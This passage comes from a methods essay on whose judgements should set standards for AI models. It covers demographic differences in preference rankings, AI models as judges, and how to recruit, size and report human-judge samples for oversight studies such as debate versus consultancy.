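Preference is a poor substitute for accuracy or safety. When Petrova and colleagues compared their preference ranking with HELM, a collection of technical tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons of trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary conversations may give users little reason to think one model is safer than another. Participants aged 55 and over declared overall ties more often than those under 35 (12.5% against 9.7%).

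### A ranking by advertising professionals

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), which covers marketing ideas, found much less variation with age. In the study, 678 people, nearly all of them working in advertising, marketing or related fields, compared 11,012 pairs of short answers from 16 models without seeing the models' names. The answers proposed insights or campaign ideas for 100 brands. Professional associations invited their members to take part.

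Ratings were broadly consistent across the four age groups from 25 to 64. The groups aged 18 to 24 and 65 to 74 seemed to differ more, but each cast fewer than 200 votes. Country made some difference. Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, while British and Australian participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat.

Shared professional training may explain why age mattered less here than in HUMAINE. Strategists of 30 and 60 have both learned to judge an idea against a client's brief, whereas two members of the public may want different things from a chatbot. The task was also much narrower, with one-sentence answers instead of open conversations.

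However, this agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because participants of all ages saw little difference between the models. The best model would beat the worst in only about 61% of direct comparisons. The middle age groups also exclude the youngest adults and include few people of retirement age, and preferences might differ most at those ages. The study is good evidence that age differences found in the public need not appear in a professional sample, but it is weak evidence that age never matters to professionals.

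### Disagreement between and within countries

Participants' country can also change how models rank. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking Prolific members, born in 75 countries, who chatted with 21 models and rated their answers. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. These are some of the largest shifts in the study, so they are not comparable with HUMAINE's average shift of 2.8. Chance may also have contributed, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people varied considerably.

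All of these participants spoke English and belonged to an online platform. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Zhang and colleagues instead surveyed nationally representative samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's sample to its population by age, gender, education and region. Participants answered in their local languages, and those in India could choose Hindi or English.

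Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies to each. One was a Llama model's standard answer. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most requests contrasted traditional, religious values with secular ones, or physical and economic security with individual self-expression.

People within each country disagreed widely. The most common position was near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people holding each of the four combinations of values. An average preference or a single typical judge would therefore misrepresent many people in countries such as India and Italy.

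The models varied much less than the people did. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 models the same questions and had GPT-4o classify the values in their answers. In English, almost all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they covered only 41% of people's preference scores. The answers leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

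Developers usually collect preferences by asking people to choose among a few generated answers, so even a representative sample can express only the preferences those answers allow. When the researchers generated four answers to a request in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none emphasising security. A religious participant shown four secular answers can only pick the least unsuitable one. Recruiting more religious participants would not solve the problem, because they would face the same choice.

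Zhang and colleagues found a simple partial remedy, which was to ask a single model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on choices from these sets expressed a chosen value better than the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, while the result for models trained on ordinary sets was close to chance. A GPT-4o judge made the choices in this training experiment, so the experiment shows that varied options make preferences easier to learn, but not how well the trained models would satisfy real people.

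*D3CODE* (2024) collected ratings of offensive language from 4,309 people in 21 countries. It argues that people disagree about what is offensive because of their individual moral values as well as their society's norms. If so, matching a sample on nationality would capture only part of the variation.

### Group differences and individual predictions

Age can change which model wins even though it reveals little about what any one person prefers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much demographics help predict individual ratings. They trained a model on 5,002 Americans' judgements of whether online comments were toxic, with an average of about 22 comments per person. The model had a separate component for each person. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation.

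Adding demographic information did not significantly improve the predictions. For people aged 25 to 34, the model scored 66.7 out of 100 without information about age, 66.6 with it, and 66.9 when people were assigned to age groups at random, on a measure that gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for larger language models. Training them on people's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, while training them on each person's own earlier ratings helped much more.

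An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer model A to model B, and the two groups are the same size. The majority preference differs between the groups, but someone who guessed each person's preference from their age would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. Age would explain 1% of the variation in individual preferences.

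Individual differences largely cancel out in a ranking based on thousands of votes, leaving the small difference between age groups, but they don't cancel out in a panel of five. Although most older people prefer B, a panel of five older people chosen at random would favour A about 41% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. With so few raters, adding more may matter more than balancing their ages.

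The ecological fallacy is assuming that an individual thinks like the average member of their group. Researchers commit it if they recruit one person over 60 and treat their answers as "the older view". Demographics predict individual ratings weakly, but this does not justify ignoring them. Orlikowski and colleagues tested what demographics add to models that already have each person's earlier ratings, which a researcher recruiting strangers does not have. The study's raters were also all American, so it provides no evidence about differences between countries.

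### Who should set the standard

Developers who know that groups disagree still have to decide whose judgement to use. They could follow a representative sample of the public, trained experts, the people an output affects most, or written rules that do not depend on a sample.

A representative public has a strong claim to set the standard because the public has to live with the result. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels choosing a model for everyone. They drew panels from their British and American samples, used each panel's average ratings to select a model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Larger panels generally made better choices. Panels drawn only from one group, such as men, tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well.

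A model that suits the population on average may not suit its minorities. In the American data, panels of 100 white people chose models that the whole population rated higher on average than those chosen by representative panels, but these choices left non-white participants worse off. No choice could have satisfied everyone, since even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it with three others. Kirk and colleagues also warn that people may prefer things that are bad for them, such as a chatbot that behaves as though it were human.

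Experts have a better claim to set the standard when a judgement depends on knowledge that most people lack. A member of the public may see nothing wrong with a confident answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Such knowledge could explain some of the cases where the DICES experts considered a conversation unsafe and the crowd did not. However, these experts also write the guidelines for raters, and a conversation could count as unsafe for promoting a brand or engaging with a controversial topic. On these questions, the experts may know the company's policy better without being better judges of whether it is right. Agreement from raters also does not confirm the experts' views if the developer chose the raters partly for agreeing, as happened with InstructGPT.

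The people an output targets may notice harm that neither experts nor the wider public would. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ annotators tended to rate content attacking their own group as more toxic than others did. In a sample that matched the census, the majority could easily outvote these annotators. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected and who can speak for them. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights may both feel that a chatbot's answer about abortion affects them. Members of the same group also often disagree, so a developer who consults three gay men can't assume that they speak for gay men in general.

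Written rules about contested subjects would still depend on who writes them, much as ratings depend on who is sampled. Rules do have the advantage that anyone can read them, and critics can object to a particular rule instead of to a hidden pattern in thousands of ratings. People also agree on some general principles. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100, factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. But reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and opinions varied widely.

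Written rules make a standard easier to inspect, but they would still depend on who applies them, so someone has to decide whose interpretation counts. The DICES raters answered 16 specific questions and still disagreed with each other and with the experts. People may not follow their own stated rules either. In the PRISM study, the qualities participants called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model.

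Whose judgement should count depends on the question. For a medicine dose, a pharmacist's judgement should outweigh a popular vote. For an insult, the views of the people it targets deserve more weight than their share of the population would give them. For the grieving user, there is little reason to impose one standard, because a chatbot can ask what kind of support the person wants. A representative sample is most useful when a developer has to make one choice for a whole population, provided the developer also checks how that choice affects smaller groups.

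### AI models as judges

Developers can also replace human judges with a language model, which is faster and cheaper. Bhat and colleagues tested this with the pairs of marketing ideas that their professionals had judged. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each chose the better idea under three sets of instructions. The researchers showed every pair twice, in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the model changed its choice.

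Across the 27 combinations of judge, instructions and type of idea, the correlation between the judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, with a median of about 0.33. The models were so evenly matched that the human ranking was uncertain, so even a perfect substitute for human judges would probably have scored below 1. Still, changing the judge or its instructions often changed the models' order, and a developer could not know which version to trust without asking people.

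A model judge's choices may favour some people's views, even though the model has no age or nationality. Aroyo and colleagues describe how Santurkar and colleagues used questions from American opinion surveys to assess how well models' answers matched those of different demographic groups. Zhang and colleagues found a narrow range of values in the answers written by 21 models, which is another reason for concern. A model might judge answers by different values from those it expresses in writing. But if its judgements lean the same way, using it to choose training data could reinforce the values that models already express most often.

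Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group is not a reliable solution. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) found that adding a demographic profile to a prompt could change up to 80% of a model's predictions, though the effect varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. These changes do not necessarily bring the answers closer to the group's real ones. A researcher who tells a model to judge as a 60-year-old Polish engineer still needs judgements from Polish engineers of about that age to check the model's answers against.

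Model judges are easier to justify for narrow tasks that researchers can check. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label which of two replies better expressed a particular value, and its labels matched their own 80% to 91% of the time. GPT-4o was measuring a property that people had already defined and was not used to judge which value was better.

HUMAINE used GPT-4.1 to classify conversations only after participants had chosen the winners, so the classifications could not affect the ranking. GPT-4o mini also monitored the conversations live and warned participants who seemed to make little effort. The researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, which was fewer than 1.6% of the sample. That is too few to explain the age differences, but a stricter filter could exclude people who write briefly or unusually, and the AI model would then help determine whose preferences count as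 human.

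## Recruiting and reporting a sample that fits the claim

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher should state in one sentence the target population, the AI output these people check and the conditions they work in. A researcher might write, "Debate helps caseworkers in British councils catch wrong AI-drafted housing benefit decisions more often than consultancy does." This sentence settles the country, the working language and the knowledge that judges need. The researcher can then ask a few councils about their caseworkers' ages, qualifications and first languages. If nobody has the figures for a trait, the researcher cannot set a quota for it and should record it as unknown.

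*Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a proposal for reporting in psychology, observes that few papers identify their target population and even fewer explain why the sample represents it, so readers assume the broadest possible generalisation. It proposes that every empirical paper state and defend its target population in the discussion section. Writing this statement before recruitment is safer, because a researcher who writes it afterwards may be tempted to define the target population to match whoever took part.

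AI training has the same gap. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, since developers collect people's judgements and then use them to decide what a model may produce. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in defining the population, establishing what the ratings measure, and combining and interpreting the ratings. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it is weaker for other developers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, note that few AI researchers have learned how to collect data, which may be part of the cause.

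D'Alonzo and colleagues also point out that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour. Two identical groups of raters could therefore produce different standards if given different instructions. A study that collects preferences should publish its instructions along with the make-up of its sample.

### Listing likely effect modifiers

The next step is to list the traits that could change the size of the protocol effect and give a reason for each. In the housing benefit study, judges who already know the rules may gain little from either protocol. Slow readers may not finish a debate within a time limit, and judges who readily trust a single adviser may do badly in consultancy.

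Writing down why a trait such as education matters to the study shows researchers what to measure. If the concern is knowledge of benefit rules, five questions about those rules will measure it better than a question about degrees. Self-ratings are a weak alternative, but Raees and Papangelis found that most studies of reliance on AI use them to measure expertise.

The list of modifiers should be short. If a researcher tests ten unrelated traits that have no influence, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One or two modifiers, chosen before data collection, are enough for most studies.

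### Broad samples and narrow ones

A narrow sample needs only one version of the materials and supports a clear claim. For example, *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), a study of bidding against people and AI agents, recruited only residents of the United Kingdom "to hold language and currency constant". But a narrow sample provides no direct evidence about anyone outside it.

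A broad sample may include too few people from each group to compare the groups. An average over judges in 35 countries may not describe any one employer's workforce. Broad samples suit claims about the general public, but a claim about a particular workforce needs a narrow sample that resembles it.

If researchers can't recruit the actual overseers, they can change the task to suit the people available. Prolific members who would be poor stand-ins for caseworkers can reasonably serve in a study of how ordinary users check a chatbot's travel advice. Many researchers have not made this adjustment. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, but around 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Only about half of the papers acknowledged the limits of recruiting lay people or using such tasks.

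### Quotas and the people who drop out

A quota fixes how many judges the researcher accepts from each group. If 35% of the caseworkers have a degree, a researcher recruiting 400 judges would accept 140 graduates and 260 non-graduates. All 400 count fully towards the average, whereas reweighting a sample with 80% graduates left the equivalent of only 177 judges.

Age quotas are easy to set, and Prolific charges no extra fee for its representative samples. These samples do not match the population on education, so a researcher who wants an education quota would have to run two studies at once, one open to members with a degree and one to members without. This costs little money but may take longer, since the rarer group fills its places slowly. Every further trait multiplies the number of groups, so two levels of education and three age bands make six groups, and adding two language groups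 makes twelve.

Quotas have the same weakness as weights, because the graduates on a platform may differ from graduates elsewhere. They can also go wrong when people drop out. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how people assign blame for harm caused by AI, 312 people opened the survey, but 94 gave up and six ran out of time. The researchers had encouraged people to leave if they struggled with the questions that screened for skills. They then excluded four people who failed both attention checks and nine who showed signs of using AI, which left 199, or 64% of those who had opened the survey. At this rate, a researcher who needs 400 judges would need about 630 people to open the survey.

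Quality checks may remove more people from one group than from another. If 200 graduates and 200 others finish a study, and 90% of the graduates but only 70% of the others pass, the final sample has 180 graduates and 140 others. Researchers can avoid this by counting only people who pass toward the recruitment target for each group. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), which asked people to assign tasks to a human or an AI worker, kept recruiting until 40 people in each batch had passed. It recruited 344 people and kept 200. Of the other 144, 107 failed the checks, 17 had tried to take part more than once, and 20 were surplus.

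This method restores the number of participants, but if the checks remove slow or inconsistent judges, the replacements will be faster or more consistent than typical members of their group. Excluding such judges can change the results substantially. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings used for RLHF and found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Researchers should therefore report their main result both with and without the people they excluded for quality.

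### Several pools, one protocol

Quotas cannot correct for traits that nobody has measured. Running the same experiment in several participant pools helps somewhat, because it can reveal differences in results like those between Mechanical Turk and Prolific on default and framing effects.

Researchers should use the same questions, time limits and hourly pay in every pool, and randomly assign judges to protocols within each pool. If debate beats consultancy by a similar margin in every pool, the result is less likely to depend on one platform's members. If the margins differ, researchers know that something about the pools matters but not what. Results from two pools are also weak evidence of how much a third would differ.

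Recruiting from more than one pool adds work, mostly in setting up each study and checking that nobody takes part twice. Pools can also share a limitation. For an American study, Prolific and Connect are different pools, but both consist of people who have chosen to take paid studies online, which many caseworkers and doctors never do.

### Translated versions

To include overseers who work in another language, researchers need translated questions that are as difficult as the originals. Even a fluent translation can make a question easier by explaining an ambiguous term, or harder by replacing a familiar name with an unfamiliar one. A subject expert who works in the second language should also confirm that the answer key is still correct, especially for questions about law or public services.

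Researchers can compare the difficulty of two language versions of the questions by giving them to bilingual people without AI help. Suppose 60 bilinguals each answer 40 questions, 20 in each language, and the researchers choose at random which half each person sees in which language. This produces 1,200 answers per language. If about 70% are right, the difference in average accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The researchers should decide beforehand what difference they can tolerate, perhaps 5 points in either direction, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that range, because finding no significant difference would not establish that the versions are equally hard.

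The check is much less precise for individual questions. About 30 people answer each question in each language, which gives a margin of error of about 23 points. Only badly altered questions will stand out. Bilingual people may also find a translation easier than people who speak only one of the languages, for instance because they recognise a phrase carried over from English.

When a study is run in another language, the AI arguments also need to be checked. Researchers can translate the English debates, which keeps the content the same, or have the models argue directly in the other language, which is closer to real use but changes the arguments as well as the judges. The better choice depends on whether the claim is about judges alone or about how a protocol performs in that language.

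### Workplaces and small confirmatory samples

Recruiting through employers reaches the overseers themselves, but it is slow and introduces a different kind of selection. Employers may refuse because of confidentiality, as Dhanorkar and colleagues found with software developers, or they may put forward their most capable staff. Employees may also feel pressure to take part, so researchers should let them decline without their manager knowing and should never give the employer individual scores. Ten people from each of three councils would be more informative than 30 from one council, where everyone may have had the same training.

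Few projects can recruit hundreds of professionals, but a study with a small group can test whether a result from platform participants also holds for professionals. Suppose 30 caseworkers each judge ten debates and ten consultancies. If about 70% of verdicts are right and the benefit of debate over consultancy varies between caseworkers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error on the average benefit is about 8 points. With only one verdict from each caseworker, it would be about 33 points, which is too wide to be useful.

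This sample could show that a 10-point benefit among Prolific participants does not become a large loss among caseworkers, but it could not distinguish a 10-point benefit from a 5-point one. Researchers should therefore state in advance which result would make them withdraw the claim about caseworkers.

Rahman and colleagues reported 11 minutes per session. At that rate, 20 verdicts take one person nearly four hours, and 30 people would spend 110 hours. Licensed professionals earn $75 to $200 an hour for AI training work, so 110 hours of their time would cost between $8,250 and $22,000. It therefore makes sense to develop the protocol with platform members and save the professionals for the final version.

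### Piloting with the people most likely to struggle

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers reporting for AI evaluations in general, including piloting the evaluation and calibrating its baselines. In an oversight study, the pilot should include the people most likely to have trouble with it, such as older judges, second-language readers and those who left school early. If a problem affects one in five people in a group, a pilot with ten members of that group has an 89% chance of including at least one person affected.

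In a pilot, the researcher can check whether the judges finish in time, understand the instructions and use the protocol as intended. The pilot also shows whether they do so well unaided that the study needs harder questions.

A pilot is far too small to estimate the protocol effect. With 20 judges per protocol and one verdict each, the margin of error is about 28 points, so a researcher who used the results to choose between two protocols would largely be choosing by luck.

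### How many judges a modifier takes

Suppose N judges each give one verdict, half of them after a debate and half after a consultancy. If σ is the standard deviation of a verdict, the standard error of the protocol effect is

2σ ÷ √N.

To test a modifier, the researcher measures the effect separately in two groups and subtracts one from the other. If a share p of the judges belongs to one group and the rest to the other, the standard error of that difference is

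2σ ÷ √(N × p × (1 − p)).

With equal groups, this is 4σ ÷ √N, twice the standard error of the protocol effect. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, the researcher needs four times as many judges to detect a difference between the groups as large as the protocol effect itself. A difference half as large takes another four times as many, or 16 times in all. In general, the sample has to grow by a factor of

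(1 ÷ (p × (1 − p))) × (protocol effect ÷ difference between groups)².

A study has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. If about 70% of verdicts are right, detecting a protocol effect of 10 percentage points therefore takes about 660 judges. The table shows how many judges a test of a modifier would need.

| Mix of the two groups | Effects differ by 10 points | Effects differ by 5 points |
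|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 4 times as many: about 2,600 | 16 times: about 10,500 |
| 80% and 20% | 6.25 times: about 4,100 | 25 times: about 16,500 |

The smaller a group's share of the participants, the larger the total sample needed to compare that group with others. Only 4.5% of the participants in the detective debates were 55 or older. With that mix, detecting a 10-point difference between older and younger judges would take over 15,000 people.

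The cost rises in proportion to the number of judges. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* and *ScrapeBench* (2026), which used Prolific members as a human baseline, both report a platform fee of one third on top of participants' pay. With that fee, each judge would cost $6 at Liu and colleagues' rate of $4.50 per session. The basic experiment would then cost about $4,000. Testing for a 10-point difference with equal groups would cost about $16,000, and testing for a 5-point difference about $63,000, before bonuses and exclusions.

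The factor of 16 comes from a statistics blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). An interaction is a difference in effect between groups. According to the post, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. In the 660-judge study, a true difference of 5 points would usually go undetected, and statistically significant estimates would average about 17 points.

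Assuming that the interaction is half the main effect is only a starting point. A follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), works through several cases. If a treatment adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, testing the interaction takes 16 times as many people as testing the main effect. If it adds 30 and 10, the factor is four, and if it adds 40 and nothing, no extra people are needed. Researchers should therefore base the sample size on the pattern they expect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 patterns, including effects that shrink, disappear or reverse in the second group.

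A researcher may want to test whether an effect found in one group is smaller in another. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the original study had 100 people and the effect is 70% smaller in the new group. A study comparing the two groups would then need 800 people to have the same statistical power as the original.

Collecting several verdicts from each judge can reduce the number of judges needed. If every judge evaluates ten debates and ten consultancies, differences in general ability cancel out, because each judge is compared with themselves. Detecting a 10-point difference between two equal groups would then take about 130 judges, or about 160 if the benefit also varies within each group with a standard deviation of 10 points. The number of verdicts stays at 2,600 or more, so the total paid for judging time falls little, if at all. The design is most useful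 when suitable people are scarce. It requires a random order of protocols, since judges may improve with practice or tire.

### Testing a modifier or narrowing the claim

If quotas match the target population on the traits that matter, 660 judges can estimate the average effect for that population, even if the effect differs between groups and the study doesn't test for those differences. A study needs to test for them only when someone needs to know the effect in each group, for example to decide whether graduates and non-graduates should use different protocols.

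Researchers sometimes need to know whether an existing result would hold in a different population. Suppose a study whose judges were 80% graduates found that debate adds 10 points, and a council whose judges are 35% graduates would adopt debate if it added at least 5. The graduate shares differ by 0.45, and 0.45 × 11.1 is 5, so the council's average gain would fall below 5 points only if graduates gained over 11 points more than non-graduates. Detecting a difference that large would take about 2,100 judges, half of them graduates, and cost nearly $13,000. Repeating the experiment with 660 judges in the council's own mix would cost about $4,000 and answer the council's question more directly.

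A trait such as age or education is worth testing as a modifier when there is a specific reason to expect that it changes a protocol's effect, the difference could change a decision, and the budget covers the necessary sample. Protocols that might harm one group are good candidates, because an average gain could hide the harm. When the sample is too small for this test, the researcher can still publish each group's result with its confidence interval, but should not conclude that the groups differ or that they are alike. The claim should then cover only the kinds of people who took part.

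### What to report

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the testing conditions, including what resources participants could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. The developers included many of the details inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all three reports.

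Readers of an oversight study need enough information to compare the judges with the overseers, as well as the judges' qualifications and how they were recruited. The template below uses invented entries for the housing benefit study.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Pool | Prolific; 1,030 people opened the study, 780 finished, 660 analysed |
| Dates | 1–14 March 2027, including weekends; both protocols ran throughout |
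| Screeners | Living in the UK (benefit rules differ elsewhere); fluent in English; laptop or desktop (long documents) |
| Age | 18–34: 30%; 35–54: 50%; 55 and over: 20% |
| Education | 35% with a degree, 65% without, set by quota |
| Language | English is the first language of 88%; results for the other 12% given separately |
| Country | All live in the UK; 84% were born there |
| Missing data | Nine gave no age; quality checks removed 12% of graduates and 17% of others |
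| Target population | Council caseworkers in Britain who check AI-drafted housing benefit decisions; their first languages are unknown |

Recruitment dates matter because the people available can change with the day and the season. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* recruited on a Sunday so that people with weekday jobs could take part. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* first ran the sessions in which participants knew they faced a person, because it needed that data to train the AI agents. Other conditions followed over the next few weeks, so the groups being compared joined at different times. Oversight researchers should run all protocols at the same time where possible, and otherwise report the dates for each.

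The figures should describe the people whose verdicts the researchers analysed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes close to the template. It names Prolific as the source, gives the residence and fluency requirements, and reports the number of excluded submissions (40) and the sex and age of the 210 people retained, who were 18 to 76 with a median age of 35. It omits education and first language, which readers would need to judge whether the sample resembles a particular group of overseers.

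### Rewriting a claim about "humans"

The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* claims more than the experiments of Carro and colleagues support. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, so fewer than that contributed to the main result. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. A population with fewer false beliefs would have less to correct.

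An abstract could state a claim that fits the sample: "Among Prolific members whose first language is English and who are not experts in the subject, accuracy on two-choice questions about science and technology rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of them began with a false belief about the topic." The title, which has less room, could use "non-expert English speakers" instead of "humans".

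The title's claim about AI models also needs narrowing. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% when the researchers did not assign it a prior belief. In their abstract, Carro and colleagues do describe the results for AI judges as mixed.

SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* also recommends discussing how the sample's characteristics might affect the finding. For this experiment, a researcher could add that experts may benefit less because they already know some of the answers, and that second-language readers may benefit less if they have little time.

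### Early proof-of-concept studies

Some researchers may object that none of this is necessary in an early study, which only has to show that a protocol can work. They are right about the expensive parts. If a randomised experiment with 40 students shows that debate helps them, then debate can help somebody, and quotas or a test of modifiers would add little to that claim. A representative sample would also waste money if the protocol changed completely a month later.

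The objection is weaker when an early study finds no benefit. A protocol that fails with hurried platform members might work with trained professionals, and a team that doesn't know who its judges were may abandon it too soon. Early judges can also influence later work, as when Wen and colleagues based a model's reward on how ten students tested programs.

Reporting the sample is cheap at any stage. Prolific already supplies age, country and languages, so researchers may only need to ask about education. At Liu and colleagues' rate of pay, even a full minute of background questions would cost about 40 cents per judge including the platform fee, or $160 for 400 judges. Researchers who skip these questions usually cannot recover the answers later, when someone wants to know why a second study with different judges failed to find the same effect.
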